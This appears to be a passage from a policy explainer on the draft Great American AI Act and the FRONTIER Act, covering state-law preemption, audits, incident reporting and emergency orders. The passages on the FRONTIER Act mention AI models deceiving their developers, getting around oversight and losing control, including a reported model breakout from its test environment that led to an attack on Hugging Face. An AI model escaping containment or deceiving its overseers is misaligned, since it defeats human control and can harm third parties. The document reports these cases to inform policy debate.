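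A state could try the same thing with AI by banning the sale of any model whose developer had not tested whether it could help with biological weapons. The law would be written as a rule about sales, which the deployment exception protects, but in practice it would require developers to test models before release. Bullock thinks the draft would probably displace a law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

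There is a reasonable argument for a narrower reading. The stated aim in the section's findings is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a law aimed at something else should survive even if it affects training. The exception for laws on offering and using AI products is also very broad, and it would protect few laws if courts disregarded it whenever a law influenced training.

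Groups opposed to the draft argue that regulating deployment cannot be separated from regulating development. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders, argues that a company can stop its model from helping to build a bioweapon only by training it not to. If so, almost any rule about a model's behavior would regulate development.

This argument goes too far, because developers also use filters, monitoring and limits on who can use a model, all of which work after release. But the letter points out that the companies' own safety frameworks treat content filters as a last line of defense. Under Bullock's test, whether a state law survives could depend on whether developers can comply with it using filters alone. Courts would have to answer that technical question again as the filters changed.

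The letter's example is California's AB 1064, a bill to keep companies from offering children AI systems that pose certain risks. Critics argued that the bill would force companies to change how they train their models. The letter presents this argument as an industry tactic, but quotes it from a post by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A company could still use the same argument against a law written about deployment.

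### Which duties in the state frontier laws would survive?

Section 121 would bar state rules on development. Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the draft would "federalize" these laws, but does not separate their individual duties, some of which concern things other than development. The table sorts the duties by the section's text.

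| State duty | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Displaced | It mostly governs testing, security and decisions before release |
| Hire an outside auditor (Illinois) | Displaced | The audit mainly checks compliance with the framework and related rules |
| File an ownership statement before developing a model (New York and Illinois) | Displaced | It is a condition for developing a model |
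| File the same statement before deploying or operating a model | Disputed | Deployment is outside the bar, but the same filing covers both |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | Disputed | The developer can publish it upon deployment, but much of it describes earlier tests |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Disputed | The result depends on whether internal use counts as deployment |
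| Report incidents involving an unreleased model | Disputed | A theft is not a developer's act, but it happens before deployment |
| Report incidents involving a released model | Preserved | The incident happens after deployment |
| Make no false statements about the risks of a released model | Preserved | The statement comes after deployment |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers (California) | Preserved | The rule is about how companies treat workers |

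A court could also treat each state law as a single package and displace all of it, as the sponsors apparently want. If the duties marked as preserved did survive, developers would not get the single standard the sponsors promise. For example, a company whose released model escaped its control and injured someone might have to report the incident to CAISI within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours.

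### The other laws at risk

Trahan's office names two more California laws that the draft would preempt. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their AI generates. The office says the draft would preempt only part of SB 942 but does not specify which part. It introduces the two laws with "including", so the list may not be complete.

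The federal replacements are much weaker. The transparency reports in section 111 would not have to describe training data, even for frontier models. Section 123 would create a pilot program for documenting AI models, with an optional template that might include the date when a model's training data ends. The draft would have CAISI develop voluntary guidelines in place of mandatory watermarks.

It is also unclear why section 121 would displace the watermarking rule. A system usually generates images after deployment, so a duty to mark them looks like a rule on use. Trahan's office may be reading the bar more broadly than its text requires.

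Bullock's list is longer. He thinks the draft would almost certainly displace AB 2013 and three other measures:

- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced a stricter law on bias in algorithms
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

He is less sure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but those companies might have to change a model's training to comply.

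More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states gave a similar warning in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released in June. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes their claim that the bar would cover laws on discrimination, privacy, and training models with copyrighted works or child abuse content. Trahan's office replies that general laws on all these subjects would survive.

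Both claims can be true. A general ban on possessing child abuse images would still apply to a company that kept them in its training data. But Texas could not enforce a ban on developing a model intended to produce such images, because that ban specifically regulates AI development. States would keep their general laws but lose the more specific ones, which are often easier to enforce against a developer.

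Some of Demand Progress' other examples look safer. Arkansas requires that a self-driving car be able to cross railroad tracks safely before it can operate, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people from unauthorized AI copies. These laws mostly concern how people use finished products, and section 121 expressly protects laws on use. A company could still challenge the Arkansas law by arguing that only its engineers can make a car comply.

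The letter's stronger point is that the cost of such challenges may lead a state attorney general with a small budget to drop a good case rather than spend years in litigation against a very rich company. The three-year limit makes this worse in one respect, because a company might only need to delay a case until the section lapsed. The sponsors could reply that the exceptions would let courts dismiss weak challenges quickly, but the exceptions would have to be clearer for that to work.

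### A timeline from January 2027

Suppose Congress had enacted the draft with effect from 1 January 2027, the same day New York's law and most of Illinois's law take effect.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The bar on state development laws begins, along with federal transparency reports, 24-hour incident reports and whistleblower protections |
| 2 March 2027 | Commerce's deadline to establish CAISI |
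| 2 June 2027 | Latest date to appoint CAISI's director, if Commerce establishes the center on its deadline |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to open the channels for incidents and for risks from internal use |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must publish frameworks and retain auditors |
| 1 January 2030 | Sections 102, 111, 112 and 121 lapse, while the whistleblower protections continue |

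The bar on state law would last three years, but the framework and audit duties would last only two. Audits would be in effect for even less time if CAISI were slow to license auditors.

The most serious gap would be in 2027. California could probably no longer enforce its rule that large developers follow their published frameworks, and the federal rule would not start until 2028. If a company promised 1,000 hours of expert testing in its framework but released a model in March 2027 after only 100, neither rule would apply. California might still sue under a general law against deceiving consumers, but it would have to show that the company had misled them.

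Incident reporting would also have a gap in the first half of 2027. Federal reporting, except for imminent dangers, might not start until the end of June, and companies could argue that section 121 had already displaced some state reporting rules.

The sponsors could close both gaps by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins. Developers would then have to follow state frameworks for another year, but most of the largest ones already follow them.

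### What would happen in January 2030?

Section 121 would not repeal any state law. When federal preemption ends, a displaced law that the state has not repealed can generally take effect again, so California could probably resume enforcing SB 53 on 1 January 2030. But the draft would forbid states to "establish" a development law during the three years, so a developer could challenge one passed in 2029, even if it was not due to take effect until 2030.

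The federal government could still collect fines for earlier violations after the law expires. A general provision of the U.S. Code preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law, unless that law expressly cancels them. A developer that missed a reporting deadline in November 2029 could therefore still face a penalty in 2030.

Trahan's office says the sunset would force Congress to stay engaged and to consider new court decisions and changes in the technology. It would also give both sides a reason to negotiate, because developers would lose their protection from state rules when supporters of regulation lost the federal audits. But each section has its own sunset clause, so a later Congress could renew the bar on state law and let the audits lapse, or do the reverse.

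Bullock worries that Congress could keep the 2026 rules in place indefinitely, even if more capable models needed stricter ones. A sunset partly addresses this because the rules would end unless Congress acted, but Congress may find it easier to renew an old law unchanged than to agree on a better one. Renewal is not certain either. According to Roll Call, political objections have helped hold up a long-term renewal of the 2015 cyber threat law that the draft would extend.

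Bullock thinks the biggest loss under section 121 would be the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. SB 53 and its counterparts were meant as a foundation for later laws. As AI becomes more dangerous, he expects states to adopt rules that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Nobody can list these laws yet, so comparing the draft only with existing state laws understates what states would give up.

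### Is there a patchwork to fix?

In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Steidler supports the sponsors' call for one national standard. He thinks the federal government is uniquely qualified to review frontier models and that preempting conflicting and burdensome state rules would serve the national interest. American Action Forum describes a growing patchwork of state laws and notes that the draft would largely preserve state authority over deployment.

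Demand Progress replies that this patchwork has not emerged, because states have deliberately made their few regulatory laws consistent with one another. That is mostly true of the three frontier laws, but the argument is less convincing for future laws, since nothing requires states that legislate later to copy California.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He said this in February, before the draft existed, so he was not endorsing section 121.

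### Floor or ceiling?

Most opponents want a federal floor, which states could exceed. In a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute before the draft came out, the AFL-CIO and other groups warned that a fixed federal framework would quickly become obsolete. The California Attorney General also asked for a floor during a 2025 fight over preemption in a defense bill. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, attorneys general from 36 jurisdictions opposed broad preemption at about the same time, arguing that it would keep states from responding quickly to new risks.

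The best reply is that a federal floor would not create a single standard. A company would still have to meet New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, even if federal law allowed more time. The strictest state could in effect set the rule for the whole country, though voters in other states would have no say in it. Opponents of preemption see this as an advantage, because one state can act when Congress does not.

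Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, goes further and calls the preemption illegitimate "as a democratic matter", because people should be able to respond to AI in real time. Her claim is too strong, since voters elect Congress too. But Congress has been much slower than the states to pass AI laws, so the worry about speed is well founded. In their letter, the state lawmakers compare the draft with earlier failures to regulate social media, which they say left families exposed to harm.

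### Would the public get enough in return?

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said states do far more on child safety and consumer protection. Route Fifty reported that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected to the draft's lack of civil rights protections. Ben Winters argued in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) that the draft would let companies do what they want while often preventing states from protecting people.

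Trahan's office answers that states would keep their laws on civil rights, work, privacy and deployment. Those laws cover many of the harms that worry the critics, but states would not keep rules that have to apply during training. The draft would replace the state frontier laws with substantial new duties on catastrophic risk, but it contains almost nothing to replace AB 2013 or a state rule on testing hiring models.

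Other opponents reject the federal duties as well. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union, call the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. The letter announced in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes the ban on state regulation as the heart of the proposal and adds that Congress could pass the draft's useful parts without preemption.

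Congress could legally do so, but it may not be politically feasible. Bullock describes the preemption as a condition of Obernolte's support for strong federal duties. "Giveaway" is also an exaggeration, given industry's reaction. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to what he called an "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists industry, labor and civil society groups among the draft's opponents.

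President Trump had already issued an executive order discouraging state AI regulation, so the White House broadly shares the aim of section 121. But Axios reported that it has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, which are what Trahan obtained in return for preemption. The White House could therefore push the sponsors for more preemption and weaker requirements.

Democrats Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, opposed the draft on the day of its release. In their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", but they did not identify any provision they wanted to change. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet introduced, and he asks which other bill does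 meet the moment.

He also sees a downside to waiting. On 12 June, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice made the company temporarily withdraw the model from the public. Without a law, he expects more decisions like this, made case by case and with little process for the company. Federal agencies need years to build the expertise for serious regulation, so he wants them to start before a crisis.

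Even so, Bullock concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption is too broad. He proposes "one-to-one preemption", in which federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits for catastrophic risk would replace state rules on the same subjects. States could still regulate training data, hiring models and chatbots for children. Companies would get less uniformity than under section 121, but the public would not lose a state protection without getting a federal one. Bullock thinks most AI safety groups, and other opponents such as child safety advocates, would then support the bill or stay neutral.

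## What did the FRONTIER Act change in July 2026?

Seven weeks after the June draft, its six backers introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which revises the draft's rules for frontier developers and drops most of its other parts. The bill meets many of the objections to the draft. It would bar far fewer state laws, make auditors publish some of their findings through the developers, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. But it has no whistleblower protections. It also has no sunset clause, so the federal duties and the bar on state laws would last until Congress repealed them.

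### Three tiers based on spending

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier models but sorts their developers differently. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, with no minimum revenue. The two higher tiers depend on what a company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
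- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also need a framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration with the Commerce Department. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor (IVO).

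AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for development and for customers would have to split the cost between the two. Assigning more of it to customer use could keep the company in a lower tier.

The table shows how some developers would change tier. Each has trained a frontier model, and spending covers 36 months.

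| Developer | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in total revenue and $1.5 billion in spending | No frontier duties | Frontier developer |
| Company with $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in spending | Frontier developer | Large |
| Company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in spending | Large, with licensed audits | Frontier developer |
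| Company with $3 billion in yearly revenue and $6 billion in spending | Large, with licensed audits | Large, with compliance audits only |
| University with $1 billion in yearly revenue and $150 million in spending | Large, with licensed audits | Frontier developer |

The best-known developers would stay in the top tier. OpenAI's revenue is far above $5 billion, and it would meet the spending threshold if it had spent an average of about $280 million a month on development, less than a tenth of its recent monthly revenue. Google, Meta and Anthropic are probably very large developers too. So is xAI, because it is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue from rockets and satellite internet would count.

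A company that raises billions but sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded start-up that has not offered a model to the public, could be one such company if it has trained a frontier model. It would then have to report a theft of its model weights, which the June draft would not have required, but it would not need a framework.

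Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that trains a frontier model would have more federal duties than under the June draft, and could be liable for the same $1 million a day as OpenAI if it ignored them. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin described the bill as covering only a handful of companies and not start-ups, which is true only of the heaviest duties.

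The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, only Congress could extend the rules to those models. The bill also repeats the June draft's odd definition of an affiliate, so the apparent exemption for directly owned AI units remains.

### Framework rules and a new official

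Commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, whereas the June draft only allowed it to. Large developers would publish their frameworks six months later, or within 90 days of qualifying as large if that came later. The requirements could stop a company from satisfying the law with vague promises, though the bill does not specify how strict the requirements must be.

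Frameworks would have to cover nine matters instead of ten. The bill drops the item on managing catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A framework would still have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally.

In return, large developers would have to send the government a confidential summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the government accepts. The government would therefore learn more about internal use than under the June draft, but the public might learn less.

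Developers would also have to send the government unredacted copies of any framework or transparency report they publish with redactions. Under the June draft, officials would not routinely have seen the redacted text. The bill still requires smaller developers' transparency reports to describe risk assessments made under a framework that these companies do not need to have.

All these documents would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The bill does not mention CAISI, the center that would have run the system under the June draft. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the official's many duties, which include writing the rules, licensing auditors, reviewing every report from developers and advising on emergency orders.

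The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. It authorizes no money for the office, and the fees it requires from large developers would cover only the cost of registration. It also sets no deadline for appointing the Under Secretary, although three sets of rules and two reporting channels would be due within 180 days. If the appointment took four months, the new official would have about two months to propose the rules, take public comments and issue the final versions. Commerce could lend CAISI's staff to the office, but the bill doesn't require this, although its sponsors could easily have done so.

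### Two kinds of audit

The June draft would have had one auditor check whether a developer followed its framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs.

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a federal license. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules closely follow Illinois's.

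Only very large developers would also need an IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would have to examine internal use as well as released models. The developer would publish these reports too, with redactions. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

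If a very large developer promised 1,000 hours of expert testing and completed them, an IVO would still judge whether that was enough. Nobody outside the government would have to make that judgment for a developer that was large but not very large, so the minimum framework rules would matter most for companies in this middle tier.

The bill fixes several problems with the June draft's audit rules:

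- Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on work, so they could not break the law merely because no auditor existed.
- An IVO could hire specialists for parts of an assessment, which would let experts on one kind of risk take part.
- An IVO that had correctly warned about a model would not lose its license because the developer ignored the warning.
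- A developer could be fined for refusing an extra assessment or failing to respond to an urgent supplemental report.

The first of these fixes could cause a long delay. If the bill took effect on 1 January 2027 and Commerce licensed the first IVO a year later, developers would have until January 2029 to hire one. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the AI industry.

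The list of offenses that carry a fine seems to contain a new mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, which requires nothing of developers, but leaves out the next one, which requires developers to keep records. The sponsors probably meant to list the record-keeping subsection instead.

An IVO still could not block a release, and a developer could still ignore its advice without being fined. But if an IVO found that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

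### What developers would report within 72 hours

The revised definition of a critical safety incident drops failures of risk-mitigation measures, so developers would no longer have to report every jailbreak. It keeps unauthorized access to weights and loss of control. It also adds the other two categories from the state laws: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk, except in tests designed to produce such deception.

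Unlike state laws, the U.S. House bill would count a theft of weights or a loss of control as an incident even if it injured no one. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they knew enough to reasonably believe it had occurred, instead of 15 days after discovering it. The separate 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life remains, and it is still unclear whether a developer that reports to the police must also tell Commerce.

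According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the loss-of-control category covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the breakout that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 23 July, Representative Erin Houchin cited the breakout as a reason for the bill.

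It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have had to report the Australian Medicare portal breach. The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's category for failed safeguards, which was the likeliest basis for requiring a report, and OpenAI could argue that its model had stayed under control and deceived nobody. If a report was required and OpenAI had enough information on 15 August, the report would have been due on 18 August. The narrower definition would spare the government thousands of trivial reports, but the government would also miss some serious ones.

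The definition of catastrophic risk has also moved closer to the state laws. The harm would have to come from a single incident, so losses from many small frauds would usually not count together. But the bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which could cover an attack that a hacker directs at every step. Information would count as public only if a similar version were available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not excuse dangerous advice by showing that a competitor's chatbot also gives it.

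### Emergency orders

Section 8 has no counterpart in the June draft. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop a model completely, cut off certain users, or allow access only with specified safeguards. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

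The Secretary could start with a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary found that the danger left no time. This provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

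Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing the next day.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 2 March | The developer applies for a hearing, well before its 11 March deadline |
| 1 April | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 7 April | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse |
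| 6 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer could not challenge the order in court until 7 April, more than five weeks after losing the use of its model. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful.

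Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who willfully broke one, or got someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions.

The weakest part of the section is its definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a model could pose a "present" risk even if no attack were close. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary suspend almost any model that gives serious help with biological weapons. A court might read it more narrowly because of the word "imminent". The sponsors could fix this by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

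An order also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly worked with them, but not an unconnected person running a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill introduced on the same day, would require developers to stay technically able to shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, although an emergency order would be of little use if the company could not carry it out.

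### The export controls on Anthropic

The Commerce Department had already shown it could take a model off the market without a law like this. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from reaching other countries, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

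Under section 8, Commerce would have had to state the basis for its order and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the information Commerce relied on, and Congress would have received a copy of the order. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, less than half the maximum for a provisional order. Anthropic would probably have had its models back before any court could review the evidence.

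The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they used export controls for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

This would protect developers, but officials could try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as keeping advanced technology from a foreign rival. The bill covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a court could question the official explanation. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and a company that depends on federal contracts might be reluctant to sue.

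### A narrower bar on state law, with no end date

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers with respect to publishing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and reporting incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

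This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock had proposed, in which federal rules replace state rules only on the same subjects. The table compares the likely effects of the June draft and the bill.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on catastrophic risk | Displaced | Displaced |
| Follow the published framework | Displaced | Disputed |
| Hire an outside auditor (Illinois) | Displaced | Displaced |
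| Report incidents involving a released model | Preserved | Displaced |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Mostly preserved | Disputed |
| Publish summaries of training data (California) | Displaced | Preserved |
| Test hiring models for bias before selling them | Displaced | Preserved |
| Do not develop models intended to make child abuse images (Texas) | Displaced | Preserved |
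| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers (California) | Preserved | Preserved |

States would keep many more of their AI laws than under the June draft, including those that protect children from AI. But within the three areas, the new bar on state laws would go further because it would also apply after a model's release.

The dispute over false statements could matter a great deal, because California's ban covers interviews and blog posts and the federal ban would not. A developer could argue that California's ban regulates what it discloses about catastrophic risk. California could reply that its ban does not require anyone to give an interview.

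The word "new" is also a problem. It could mean obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force. It could also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors clearly want to displace the existing laws, and the ban on enforcing state rules as well as adopting them supports the second reading. Deleting "new" would remove the doubt.

A state might also be able to go further than the sponsors expect, for example by forbidding the release of any model that fails a government safety test. The sponsors' list of subjects to take from the states covers disclosure, private audits and incident reports, but not safety standards themselves.

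However, the clause may be too broad on incidents. It applies to reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic risk. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a hospital's AI model to report errors that injured patients. The section's heading refers to frontier AI, which supports a narrower reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting problems could extend the clause to patient and consumer safety laws.

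The bar on state law would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the first IVO assessments could take much longer. Illinois's audit requirement would end before its first audits in 2028. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties only after opting in under rules that Commerce may write, and Commerce would have no deadline for writing them.

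The June draft's bar on state law would have lapsed after three years. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, objects that the FRONTIER Act would restrict states permanently. A later Congress could repeal the bar, but supporters of stronger state laws would have to win a vote to end it, whereas under the June draft they would only have needed to block a renewal. The FRONTIER Act also makes the federal duties permanent, which partly compensates for this because the audits would not expire if a future Congress did nothing.

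### How did people react?

Bullock had concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, and his main objection was the breadth of its preemption. He called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. His change of mind is good evidence that narrowing the preemption made a difference.

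Trahan's office collected these reactions to promote the bill, so they are not a fair sample, but several of the supporters quoted still want changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a research group on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said important issues remained.

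Supporters also disagree about what kind of bill it is. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it as "light-touch" and liked that it leaves most of the AI industry alone. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

Carson's group welcomed the changes since June but criticized the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The omission is a serious weakness, because employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its framework. Congress could still pass the separate whistleblower bill that the June draft's protections were based on.

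Carson also objects that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it. This is only partly right, because an IVO would make its own judgment about a very large developer, and the Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. But a developer could still release a model that failed the IVO's test if the model didn't present an imminent danger.

### Where does the bill stand?

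The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and no action after the referral. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

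Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead signed an accord on frontier model safety. The companies promised internal controls, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

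The accord overlaps with the FRONTIER Act's audit rules, but it is voluntary. Opponents of the bill could cite it as evidence that companies will accept audits without a law. Supporters could answer that the companies have now agreed to outside audits in principle, so they have less reason to oppose a law requiring audits.

In June, Trahan told reporters that something needed to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. The 119th Congress was due to end on 3 January 2027, and any bill that had not passed both chambers by then would die. Congress could still attach the text to a larger bill before that date. Otherwise, a member of the next House would have to reintroduce it, and the committees would have to start over. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's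 law would take effect on 1 January, two days before the 119th Congress ended.
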